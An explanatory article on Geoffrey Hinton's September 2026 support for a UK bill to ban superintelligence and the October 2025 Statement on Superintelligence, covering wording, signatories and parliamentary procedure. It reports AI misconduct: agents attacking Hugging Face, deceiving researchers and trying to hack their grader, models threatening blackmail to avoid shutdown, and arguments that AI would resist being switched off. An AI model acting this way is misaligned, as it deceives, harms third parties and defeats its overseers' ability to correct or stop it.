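# Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 call for a superintelligence ban and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

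## Who is Geoffrey Hinton, and what are the two calls?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has spent much of his time warning that people could lose control of AI. On 22 October 2025, he was one of many signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than humans) until two conditions are met. On 7 September 2026, he was named as a supporter of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons the next day.

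Signing a statement and supporting a bill are different kinds of commitment. People who disagree about almost every detail of AI policy can sign the same sentence, but anyone who supports a bill can expect questions about its definitions, offences and penalties.

### Hinton's career and standing

Hinton, a Londoner born in 1947, studied at Cambridge and took his doctorate at Edinburgh. He spent most of his career on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. He helped develop and popularise backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. He originally wanted to find out how the brain learns. "I sort of failed at that," he told Zhao (2025), adding that the technology had come about as a kind of side effect.

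For decades the results were modest. The National (2025) dates the change to 2012, when greater processing power and high-speed internet hastened breakthroughs. That year Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that could identify basic objects in pictures. Hinton started a company based on this work. Google later bought it, for $44 million according to Fortune (2024), and Hinton worked at Google for ten years. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

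Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told Zhao that he was leaving anyway, having always planned to retire at 75, but that he timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May. Journalists often go further and describe it as a resignation on principle, and Fortune reported that he retired to free himself from corporate constraints on what he could say.

Campaigners have good reason to want Hinton's name. He helped to invent the technology, he no longer has an employer to protect, and nobody can plausibly tell him that he doesn't understand how it works. His admission that he cannot see a path that guarantees safety, made in an interview reported by Hogg (2023) in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, also matters for a technical reason. Engineers do not write a neural network's behaviour line by line; it emerges from training, and even specialists can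 explain only part of it afterwards. Hinton's expertise does not make him an authority on criminal law or treaties, and one can accept his diagnosis while doubting a particular remedy.

At the end of May 2023, Hinton's name was at the top of a list of several hundred experts who had signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hogg described this as a call for urgent regulation, but the statement does not mention regulation, law, government or prohibition. ControlAI lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three companies that build the most advanced systems. They were probably willing to sign partly because the statement called the danger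 grave without proposing what anyone should do about it, as the calls of 2025 and 2026 both do.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

Researchers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system that matches human intelligence across many subjects. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* describes superintelligence as one step beyond AGI. The Future of Life Institute's release on the October 2025 statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, as now listed on its website), defines it more fully as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The Sobel bill defines it differently, but both definitions describe a system that outclasses people.

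Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The argument that superintelligence might lead there starts from something quite ordinary. Anyone who gives a capable system a complicated goal leaves it to work out the intermediate steps, or subgoals. Some subgoals help with nearly every goal. A system that someone switches off cannot finish its task, so staying switched on is useful, and so is having more computing power, or fewer people in a position to interfere. No programmer has to put these subgoals in. In a weak system they cause little trouble, since its operators notice and step in. In a system much more capable than its operators, they might not notice, or might not be able to step in. (Hinton often speaks of what an AI "wants". The argument does not need the system to have feelings or desires, only that it selects actions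 which lead to a certain result.)

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview in which Hinton gave his favourite illustration, an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in, and so probably did not intend that. More intelligence therefore removes the danger of crude misunderstanding, but a system can still model what people meant without giving their welfare any weight. Hinton said of AI systems that "at present, their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal they have. He thought even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

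In 2023, according to Hogg's report, Hinton said that AI systems will persuade people not to turn them off, having learned from every novel ever written and everything Machiavelli wrote. Fortune also quoted him comparing humanity to the owner of a very cute tiger cub. He said that "unless you can be very sure" that the cub will not want to kill when it grows up, you should worry.

By September 2026 he had a more concrete example. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Ma, Hinton's reading is that the agents were told to find out how to exploit a software flaw, but also worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the researchers about what they had done. This is decent evidence for the first half of the argument, since it shows systems in use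 today taking steps that nobody asked for, including concealment. It is weaker evidence for the second half, permanent loss of control, because people did find out, and OpenAI has disclosed further incidents since. That conclusion assumes that a much more capable system would hide its conduct much better, which seems likely enough but is an extrapolation.

Hinton accepts that the outcome depends on what the system is built to care about. If a more intelligent AI had human well-being as its main concern, he told his interviewer, "then maybe we're safer". If researchers learned how to build in that concern reliably, the main reason for the ban would no longer apply. The October 2025 statement allows for this by making scientific consensus on safety one of its two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

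### The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, and its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. It is best known for open letters. In March 2023 it circulated one asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed it. In Hardin's release, the institute favours controllable AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, but objects to the race towards systems that would replace people.

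ControlAI has the narrower aim of preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence, and it focuses on legislators. In Westminster it advises on bills, amendments and debates. It had already worked with Sobel in 2026 on a proposed amendment to a cyber security bill, which would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI with the superintelligence bill. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Sobel gave his own reasons in PoliticsHome before he introduced the bill, writing that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown and that "nobody will control it once it exists".

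The two groups share some supporters. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, has a supportive quotation on ControlAI's campaign page. Like Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry has supported both efforts, signing the October 2025 statement and urging MPs to take up ControlAI's bill.

### How a private member's bill works

Ministers introduce almost all British legislation, and the government controls most of Parliament's time. A private member's bill is a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister. MPs can bring one in three ways. Twenty MPs win the right in a lottery at the start of each session, and their "ballot bills" get priority for debating time. Any MP may present a bill without a speech, and an MP may also use the Ten Minute Rule, as Sobel did.

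Under that rule the MP has ten minutes to make the case for the bill after Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when the chamber has an audience. One opponent may then speak for about as long. If anyone objects, MPs vote on whether the bill can be introduced; otherwise it is introduced without a vote. The sponsor takes a "dummy bill", which needs no actual text, to the clerk's table and names a day for second reading, the first debate on the bill's principle. The Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* notes that sponsors who mainly want publicity are unlikely to print a bill, though an unprinted bill can go no further than second reading. Sobel's bill was unusual because ControlAI had published a full draft the day before.

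The Commons normally sets aside only thirteen Fridays a session for private members' bills, and only the first bill on each Friday's list is certain of a debate. Speeches have no time limit, so an opponent can keep talking until the sitting ends. Supporters can force a decision if 100 of them turn up, but they rarely do on a Friday. A bill that MPs have not reached by 2.30pm can still advance, but a single objection stops it. If a bill requires new public spending, only the government can move the necessary resolution, which gives ministers something close to a veto. The Sobel bill might well need one because it would create powers to monitor AI development.

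The session figures in the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* add up to 806 ten minute rule bills between 2010 and 2024, of which five became law. None of the 254 introduced in the last four of those sessions passed. Ballot bills did far better, with 83 of 220 succeeding.

Those figures somewhat overstate how hard it is to pass a bill this way, because many sponsors aren't seriously trying to. According to the UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)*, Ten Minute Rule bills are often a chance to voice an opinion. Private members' bills can also work indirectly. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* recounts how one MP's objection blocked a bill against upskirting in 2018, after which the government introduced its own legislation. That kind of influence is the realistic hope for a bill without ministers behind it, and Hinton's support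 helps such a campaign more than it would help a bill that already had the votes.

### Dates

- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google and, at the end of the month, signs the extinction-risk statement.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute publishes the Statement on Superintelligence, with Hinton among the first signatories.
- 7 September 2026: ControlAI publishes its draft bill, and Hinton's remarks in support appear the same day.
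- 8 September 2026: Sobel introduces the bill. The government will not back it but is "exploring" narrower measures, reports Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.
- 11 September 2026: more than 70 MPs and peers write to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They ask him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, who gives Friday 13 November as the date for second reading.

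## What did the October 2025 statement ask for, and who signed it?

The people behind the thirty-word statement disagreed about whether it called for a ban, and each side could cite its text. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, signed it and said it did not call for a ban. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised it, said experts wanted to ban superintelligence.

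### The wording

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". That goes further than most proposals for regulating AI, which let companies continue developing it if they follow certain rules. A prohibition also differs from a voluntary pause because someone with authority over the companies must impose it.

The statement's proposed ban covers development as well as release. A ban on release alone would let a company build a superintelligence in its own data centre and test it there indefinitely. But the argument about loss of control applies inside the laboratory too, since a system that can outwit its operators could do so before release. Press coverage sometimes missed this distinction. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened by reporting that the group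 wanted a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", although its next sentence correctly referred to development. At least one signatory also blurred the distinction. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wrote in a comment for Hardin's launch release that such a technology "must not be unleashed" until developers know it cannot escape human control, which sounds more like a rule about release.

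The statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" agreement of two kinds, which makes the ban the default. It has no expiry date, and nobody has to prove danger to keep it. Anyone who wants to end it has to show that both conditions have been met. These conditions are only a minimum, so a government could keep the ban for another reason after they were met without contradicting the statement.

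The statement requires "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the ban, as well as "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable. The ban would stand if researchers agreed that they had solved the safety problem but the public still didn't want superintelligence, or if the public were enthusiastic but researchers were divided.

The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* gave the condition as consensus that superintelligence "can be developed safely". The published text requires consensus that it "will be done" safely, which is harder to satisfy. Researchers might agree that someone could build superintelligence safely, given enough time and care, and still doubt that the companies now racing each other will do so.

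### What the sentence leaves out

The sentence specifies no enforcer, law, penalty or starting date. It also leaves open who would judge whether a consensus exists and, perhaps most awkwardly, what counts as development. The term could cover only the final training run that produces a superintelligence, or years of research leading up to it.

Supporters have filled these gaps in different ways. Tegmark told O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that he wanted to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in". He evidently had American action in mind, at least as a start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper from the following month, builds on the statement by proposing a pact between states that would postpone superintelligence, potentially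 for decades. The drawbacks it lists include leaks of sensitive information through verification, and costs to industry and financial markets. Signing the October statement did not mean agreeing to this pact or its drawbacks, since the statement's wording would fit an American statute as well as a treaty with inspectors.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thought this vagueness made the statement counterproductive. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who signed the statement, recounts the dispute in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. Ball objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without worldwide coordination, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. As Mowshowitz understands the objection, such coordination would create a global organisation with practically unchecked power, which Ball considers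 worse.

Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that this matters. It probably matters somewhat, because a nineteenth-century factory inspector could recognise a child, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence and a regulator might not recognise one until late. But this is a reason to draft a ban carefully, and Tegmark is still right on his main point, that people can reasonably say what they want to stop before they have worked out how to stop it.

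The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement on similar grounds. He argued that people should first say that they care, and can then produce specific plans. He also asked Ball why even the implementation Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed because he thought the statement was basically common sense, but admitted that it "is not an actual detailed policy proposal".

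### The preamble

In a short preamble above the sentence, the Future of Life Institute says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". It adds that many leading companies have said they aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and lists the harms that people fear. These include economic obsolescence, disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, threats to national security, and "even potential human extinction".

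People on such a long list can have different reasons for signing. In his comment for the launch, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and earn fortunes from advertising, but did not mention extinction. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone expects a catastrophe, though many signatories do.

The institute says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures object. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A legislator may privately think the race to superintelligence is reckless but keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric, and so may half of their colleagues. With a public list of names, each of them can see that others agree and that those others know it too.

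The Center for AI Safety used nearly the same formula in 2023 to introduce its *Statement on AI Risk*, the extinction statement that Hinton also signed. That introduction described the people on the list as those who "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", while the 2025 introduction described them as people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The 2025 wording is firmer but still milder than the statement it introduces, because someone can oppose a rush and still favour developing superintelligence slowly. The campaign's sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, includes a ready-made post that softens the statement in the same way. It invites people to join a call to "ban the reckless development of superintelligence" until someone knows how to make it safe and keep it under control. The word "reckless" is not in the statement, and the post drops the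 condition about public buy-in.

### The signatories

The list's scientific authority comes mainly from Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed. Signatories ranged politically from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, signed too. Religious figures on the list include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim.

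This breadth was partly deliberate. O'Brien describes the presence of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as the institute's attempt to reach Trump's supporters, at a time when Trump's own staff were trying to reduce limits on AI development. Tegmark said the argument had previously been mostly "the nerds versus the nerds" and had now gone mainstream. Bannon's name makes the demand harder to dismiss as partisan, though it adds nothing to the technical case.

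By the end of October the signatories also included eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers stand out most because a prohibition would apply to their own employers. Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. Harrison Dupré noted in *Steves Unite* that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had not signed, though both had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

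The number of signatures rose quickly. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than 1,000 at the launch. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 the same day, and by that evening the institute had announced over 15,000. The institute's end-of-month newsletter was headlined *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, though its text gave the number as "almost 65,000". In early 2026, the campaign group PauseAI reported more than 110,000 in *Don't Let AI Companies Gamble With Our Future*.

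The highest and latest signature count is 134,015, from the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters. The list showed the same number in February and June 2026, so the counter had probably stopped by June and the true total may be higher.

The institute says it checks all published signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review them. When the total stood at 71,390, it included 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition run by the campaign group Ekō. A forum user, plex (2025), suspected in *Statement on Superintelligence* that Ekō checked its signatures less strictly, but these made up only about 7 per cent of the total at that point. A bigger reason for caution is that anyone could sign, so the total measures the campaign's reach rather than expert opinion. The named list is a better guide to expert opinion, although the people on it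 also chose to join.

### A ban or a safety requirement?

In a comment for the launch, Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. In the same release, Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". Most headlines also used the word "ban", and CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* added "for now". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* used "moratorium", which Russell had also rejected.

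The statement can be read as a ban or as a safety requirement because a ban with conditions for ending it has the same logical form as a safety requirement. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. People could call this a ban on unapproved drugs, but hardly anyone does, because companies regularly get their drugs approved. The more remote approval looks, the more natural it is to call such a rule a ban. No developer of superintelligence could have met the statement's conditions in October 2025, so the prohibition would at first have worked as a ban, whatever its purpose.

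Russell has a point that the statement doesn't propose a ban or moratorium in "the usual sense", since a moratorium usually runs for a fixed period and an ordinary ban has no built-in exit. But his summary leaves out public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. Under the statement, even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain forbidden if the public refused it. The comparison with medicines also fails, because drug companies can make and test a compound before anyone approves it for sale, while the statement would prohibit "development" itself. "A ban, for now" is closer to the text than either Russell's description or an unqualified "ban".

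The signatories also disagreed about whether the ban should ever end. Bengio's comment was about what scientists must establish "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he evidently regards the conditions as a route to building it. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary", a view that a scientific consensus on safety seems unlikely to change. Both could sign because the statement only rules out lifting the ban before its conditions are met.

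People also disagree about how much the prohibition would cover. Mowshowitz reads it as forbidding only actions that, under anything like present conditions, have a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence, and as leaving ordinary AI alone. He adds that the statement's loudest critics mostly don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it becomes less reassuring as superintelligence gets closer, because more of the leading companies' normal work would then have a substantial chance of producing it.

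Others think the prohibition has to be broad to work. One commenter on Mowshowitz's piece, who claimed to have signed, wanted to prohibit AGI as well. The commenter argued that once a system matches a person, adding hardware to make it think faster or run parallel copies is enough to make it superhuman, so nobody could forbid superintelligence while permitting AGI. Ball, on the opposite side, came to a similar view of the scope. He said he would have kept silent if the statement had simply been "we shouldn't do this ever". He worried about the demand for proof of safety because he could not see how existing research would continue under it.

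### The March 2023 letter

The statement made quite different demands from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that the institute published on 22 March 2023, although some coverage treated it as a sequel. According to the institute's summary in *FLI Open Letters*, the earlier letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for "at least 6 months". GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, had come out about a week before. The letter warned of AI-generated propaganda, extreme automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a loss of control over civilisation. Hinton did not sign it, but it drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari, who all also signed the 2025 statement.

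The 2023 letter set a threshold that engineers could recognise, a start date and a minimum duration, so anyone could check whether the laboratories had complied. None of the major ones had, and Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. The 2025 statement applied to a kind of system that did not yet exist, and its prohibition would last indefinitely. It set no deadline, so there is no date on which it can be said to have failed. At least on the narrow reading, it asked for less than the 2023 letter in the short run, but possibly for far more in the long run.

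Mowshowitz places the statement between the 2023 extinction statement and the pause letter of the same year. It prescribes more than the extinction statement, which only set a priority, but does not demand that anyone stop training ordinary models now. He declined to sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed, and he now calls that a mistake. In his view, the letter weakened the extinction statement that followed, and for years opponents used it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023. That experience may help explain why some signatories, including Russell, were so keen in 2025 to say what they were not asking for.

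### Hinton's signature

Hinton appears to have signed without adding a comment. Hardin's release quotes eleven signatories, but not Hinton. O'Brien and The Decoder both name him but quote only other people. PauseAI displays a remark of his near the statement, but it is older and not about the statement. In it, he says that for anyone who takes the existential risk seriously, it "might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further".

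When Bloomberg named Hinton in a headline about a ban, the only evidence was his signature. The signature shows that he accepted the sentence, but not whether he read it as Russell or as Tegmark did, how much AI research he thought it should cover, or who he thought should enforce it.

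## What did Hinton say in September 2026, and was it a call for a ban?

On 7 September 2026, the day before Alex Sobel introduced his bill, The Times and the Daily Mail published the same two sentences from Hinton. He said it would be "very foolish" to develop superintelligence now, when there is no scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and keep it under control. He also warned that losing control of an AI more intelligent than us could be catastrophic and might even lead to human extinction. Neither sentence contains the word "ban" or mentions Parliament, ministers or the law. The Daily Mail nevertheless reported in its headline that he was calling on the government to ban the development of superintelligent systems.

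### Where the two sentences came from

ControlAI released a statement with the full draft bill attached, and the regulatory news service MLex logged it at 11:47 GMT (*UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). Two newspapers carried identical wording from Hinton on the day of the campaign launch, which usually means someone sent them a prepared comment. Hinton therefore probably gave the sentences in writing, which would explain why they are so compact and why nobody seems to have asked him what sort of law he had in mind.

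The remarks had reached Russia by the evening. ИноСМИ's *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026) translates Shivali Best's Daily Mail article, while Вести.Ру's *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества* summarises the report in The Times. The first renders Hinton's "very foolish" as "extremely reckless", and the second renders it as "extremely unwise". ИноСМИ also wrote its own headline, which turned his warning into a forecast that humanity will die out.

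The two articles differ more seriously over who wants the ban. According to the Daily Mail's headline, Hinton wants it. According to the summary by Вести.Ру, Hinton warns of the danger and ControlAI campaigns for the ban, which is closer to what Hinton said.

Best's article also quotes Hinton as saying in 2025 that people are finished unless they find a way to survive alongside systems much smarter and more powerful than they are, and that they must resist those in the technology industry who want no regulation of AI at all. Best contrasts this with Sam Altman's warning to the US Senate in May 2025 that European-style rules would be disastrous. But Hinton was arguing for regulation in 2025, and many people who want AI regulated oppose a ban. A reader who combined that quotation with his newer remark could easily think that Hinton had set out a policy.

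### How strong is the inference?

Calling something very foolish is not the same as asking the state to ban it. The difference is smaller here than it would be for a risk people take mostly with their own lives, because a company that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone. But someone could still agree with every word of Hinton's comment and oppose a ban, for instance because they thought no government could enforce it or feared that less careful countries would carry on.

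According to the translation by ИноСМИ, Best wrote that Hinton made his statement in support of the bill. The long title in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* begins with provision to "prohibit the development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligent systems, and the first purpose it lists is to prevent their development in the United Kingdom. Anyone who supports the bill must, to be consistent, want a ban, at least in Britain. Journalists were therefore justified in calling the legislation itself a ban, as Perrigo (2026) did in TIME the next day in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

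Did Hinton really support the bill, or did a campaign group and a headline writer make too much of a general warning? The question is reasonable because his support for a campaign had been overstated before. In December 2025, California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, an article about ControlAI's British campaign, said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the group's global campaign. A correction withdrew the claim on the grounds that the campaign page mentioned the two men only as signatories.

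It is also unclear whether Hinton endorsed ControlAI's Canadian campaign, which asks Canada to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* lists him among the campaign's expert endorsers. But in early June 2026, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* included endorsements from Stuart Russell, Daniel Kokotajlo and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, but not from Hinton. He may have endorsed it later, or the tracker may have made the same mistake as the December article.

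The evidence from September is much better than this. Hinton made a new statement specifically about superintelligence on the eve of the bill, and a national newspaper reported that he did so in support of it. He had also signed a call for "a prohibition" eleven months earlier, so he already held the position the headline gave him. He very likely wants some legal prohibition on developing superintelligence under present conditions. Nothing in his two sentences indicates whether he has a view on the bill's offences, penalties or treatment of precursors.

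Support for a cause was also reported as support for a particular bill when politicians were counted. ControlAI said that more than 135 British parliamentarians had supported its campaign, but Вести.Ру reported that more than 130 of them supported the bill. According to Stan, only a little over 70 MPs and peers signed the 11 September letter in favour of the bill. Some of the others may have agreed with the letter without signing it, but the number who supported the campaign does not measure support for Sobel's bill.

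The Daily Mail's headline therefore gave a fair account of Hinton's position but didn't accurately reflect what he said. "Backs bill to ban" would have been accurate without being longer. Bloomberg's October 2025 headline was better supported, because the statement Hinton signed did ask for a prohibition.

### The September remarks beside the October sentence

Hinton's comment reads like a condensed version of the October 2025 statement. The table compares the two, using the October wording as Hardin gives it.

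| | October 2025 statement | Hinton's remarks of 7 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | "We call for a prohibition" | A judgement that development would be "very foolish" |
| Activity | "the development of superintelligence" | Developing superintelligence |
| Timing | Until both lifting conditions hold | Now |
| Scientific condition | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | No scientific consensus that it "can be developed" safely and under control |
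| Public condition | "strong public buy-in" | None |
| Danger | None in the sentence itself | Loss of control, possibly extinction |

The small change in wording from "will be done" to "can be developed" matters most, because it weakens the condition for lifting a ban. One laboratory's proven method would satisfy "can", even if nobody else intended to use it. "Will" also depends on whether every company would use the method when a rival is ahead, and on whether anyone would check. In 1986 engineers already knew how to build and run a safe nuclear reactor, but that did not prevent the explosion at Chernobyl.

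Hinton was describing the present when he said there is no consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely. This is a bleaker claim than saying there is no consensus that it will be developed safely, because a scientist who doubts that safe development is possible must also doubt that it will happen. His wording sets a lower bar only if someone turns it into a rule for when development may start, and he did not offer it as one.

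It would be unwise to conclude from the word "can" that Hinton had relaxed his standard, since he may have meant nothing by the change. Another signatory, writing a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, described the October statement as a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is consensus that "it can be developed safely". The Daily Beast had paraphrased it the same way at the launch. People seem to write "can" when they recall the sentence from memory.

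Hinton's September remarks leave out public consent. The RUSI commentary kept it, so paraphrases do not always omit it. But a two-sentence comment to a newspaper has little room, and the omission is weak evidence that Hinton no longer cares about public consent.

The word "now" is new. It ties Hinton's judgement to current knowledge and, like the October statement, leaves open whether developing superintelligence would be wise once scientists agreed that it was safe.

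Hinton also gave a reason, which the October 2025 sentence he signed does not include. Of the many harms listed in the Future of Life Institute's preamble, he named only loss of control and extinction. His remarks are far better evidence of what worries him than his signature, because he described the danger in his own words.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Five days after Hinton's remarks, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the companies a ban would affect, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

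Two things had changed his mind. The first was automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building better ones. Amodei, who calls this recursive self-improvement, wrote that it was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

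Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can report incidents and inspect both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, including waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei expected stark limits on what that could achieve.

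None of this amounts to a ban. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he named no level of capability that companies must not reach. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them for that purpose to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

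Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. His objection applies most strongly to the second step, in which competitors would agree among themselves how fast to go. The first step would at least put outsiders inside the companies. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws.

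### The radio interview of 14 September

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Hinton went on Australia's ABC Radio National Breakfast and explained his views more fully. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's warning sensible. He said that most experts now expect systems more intelligent than people within a decade, that nobody knows whether people can control them, and that it would be foolish to build them before someone solves that problem.

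Within a week, the press had reported that Hinton supported a ban and that he supported a slowdown. These are different policies, though they are compatible, since a government could forbid superintelligence and also want companies to take more care with less capable AI. A company could follow Amodei's plan fully and still build superintelligence, only later and with evaluators watching. Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible, but that did not commit him to Amodei's three steps. His remark about what would be foolish goes further than those steps, because it makes solving the control problem a condition of building superintelligence at all.

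"Foolish" had also appeared in the newspaper comment a week earlier. The repetition is minor evidence that the earlier wording was Hinton's own, even if he gave it to the newspapers through a campaign.

The interviewer asked how a superintelligent system could do irreparable harm. Hinton mentioned engineered viruses, mass manipulation and attacks on banks, power and water, but thought that listing the routes missed the point. In his view, there are too many for people to block them all, so the task is to make sure the system never wants to take any. As evidence that the problem has already begun, he said of current models that "we've seen them threatening to blackmail people if they're turned off". They did so in safety tests, which show that a model is capable of such behaviour but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

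Hinton repeated his doubts about switching such systems off in a CNN interview that week. A Republican US senator had just tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, but a fellow Republican's objection blocked it. Hinton said that a "kill switch" would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). If he is right, a government cannot rely on turning superintelligence off if something goes wrong, so it must decide whether to allow it before companies build it. That is a much better argument for a prohibition than anything in his two sentences of 7 September.

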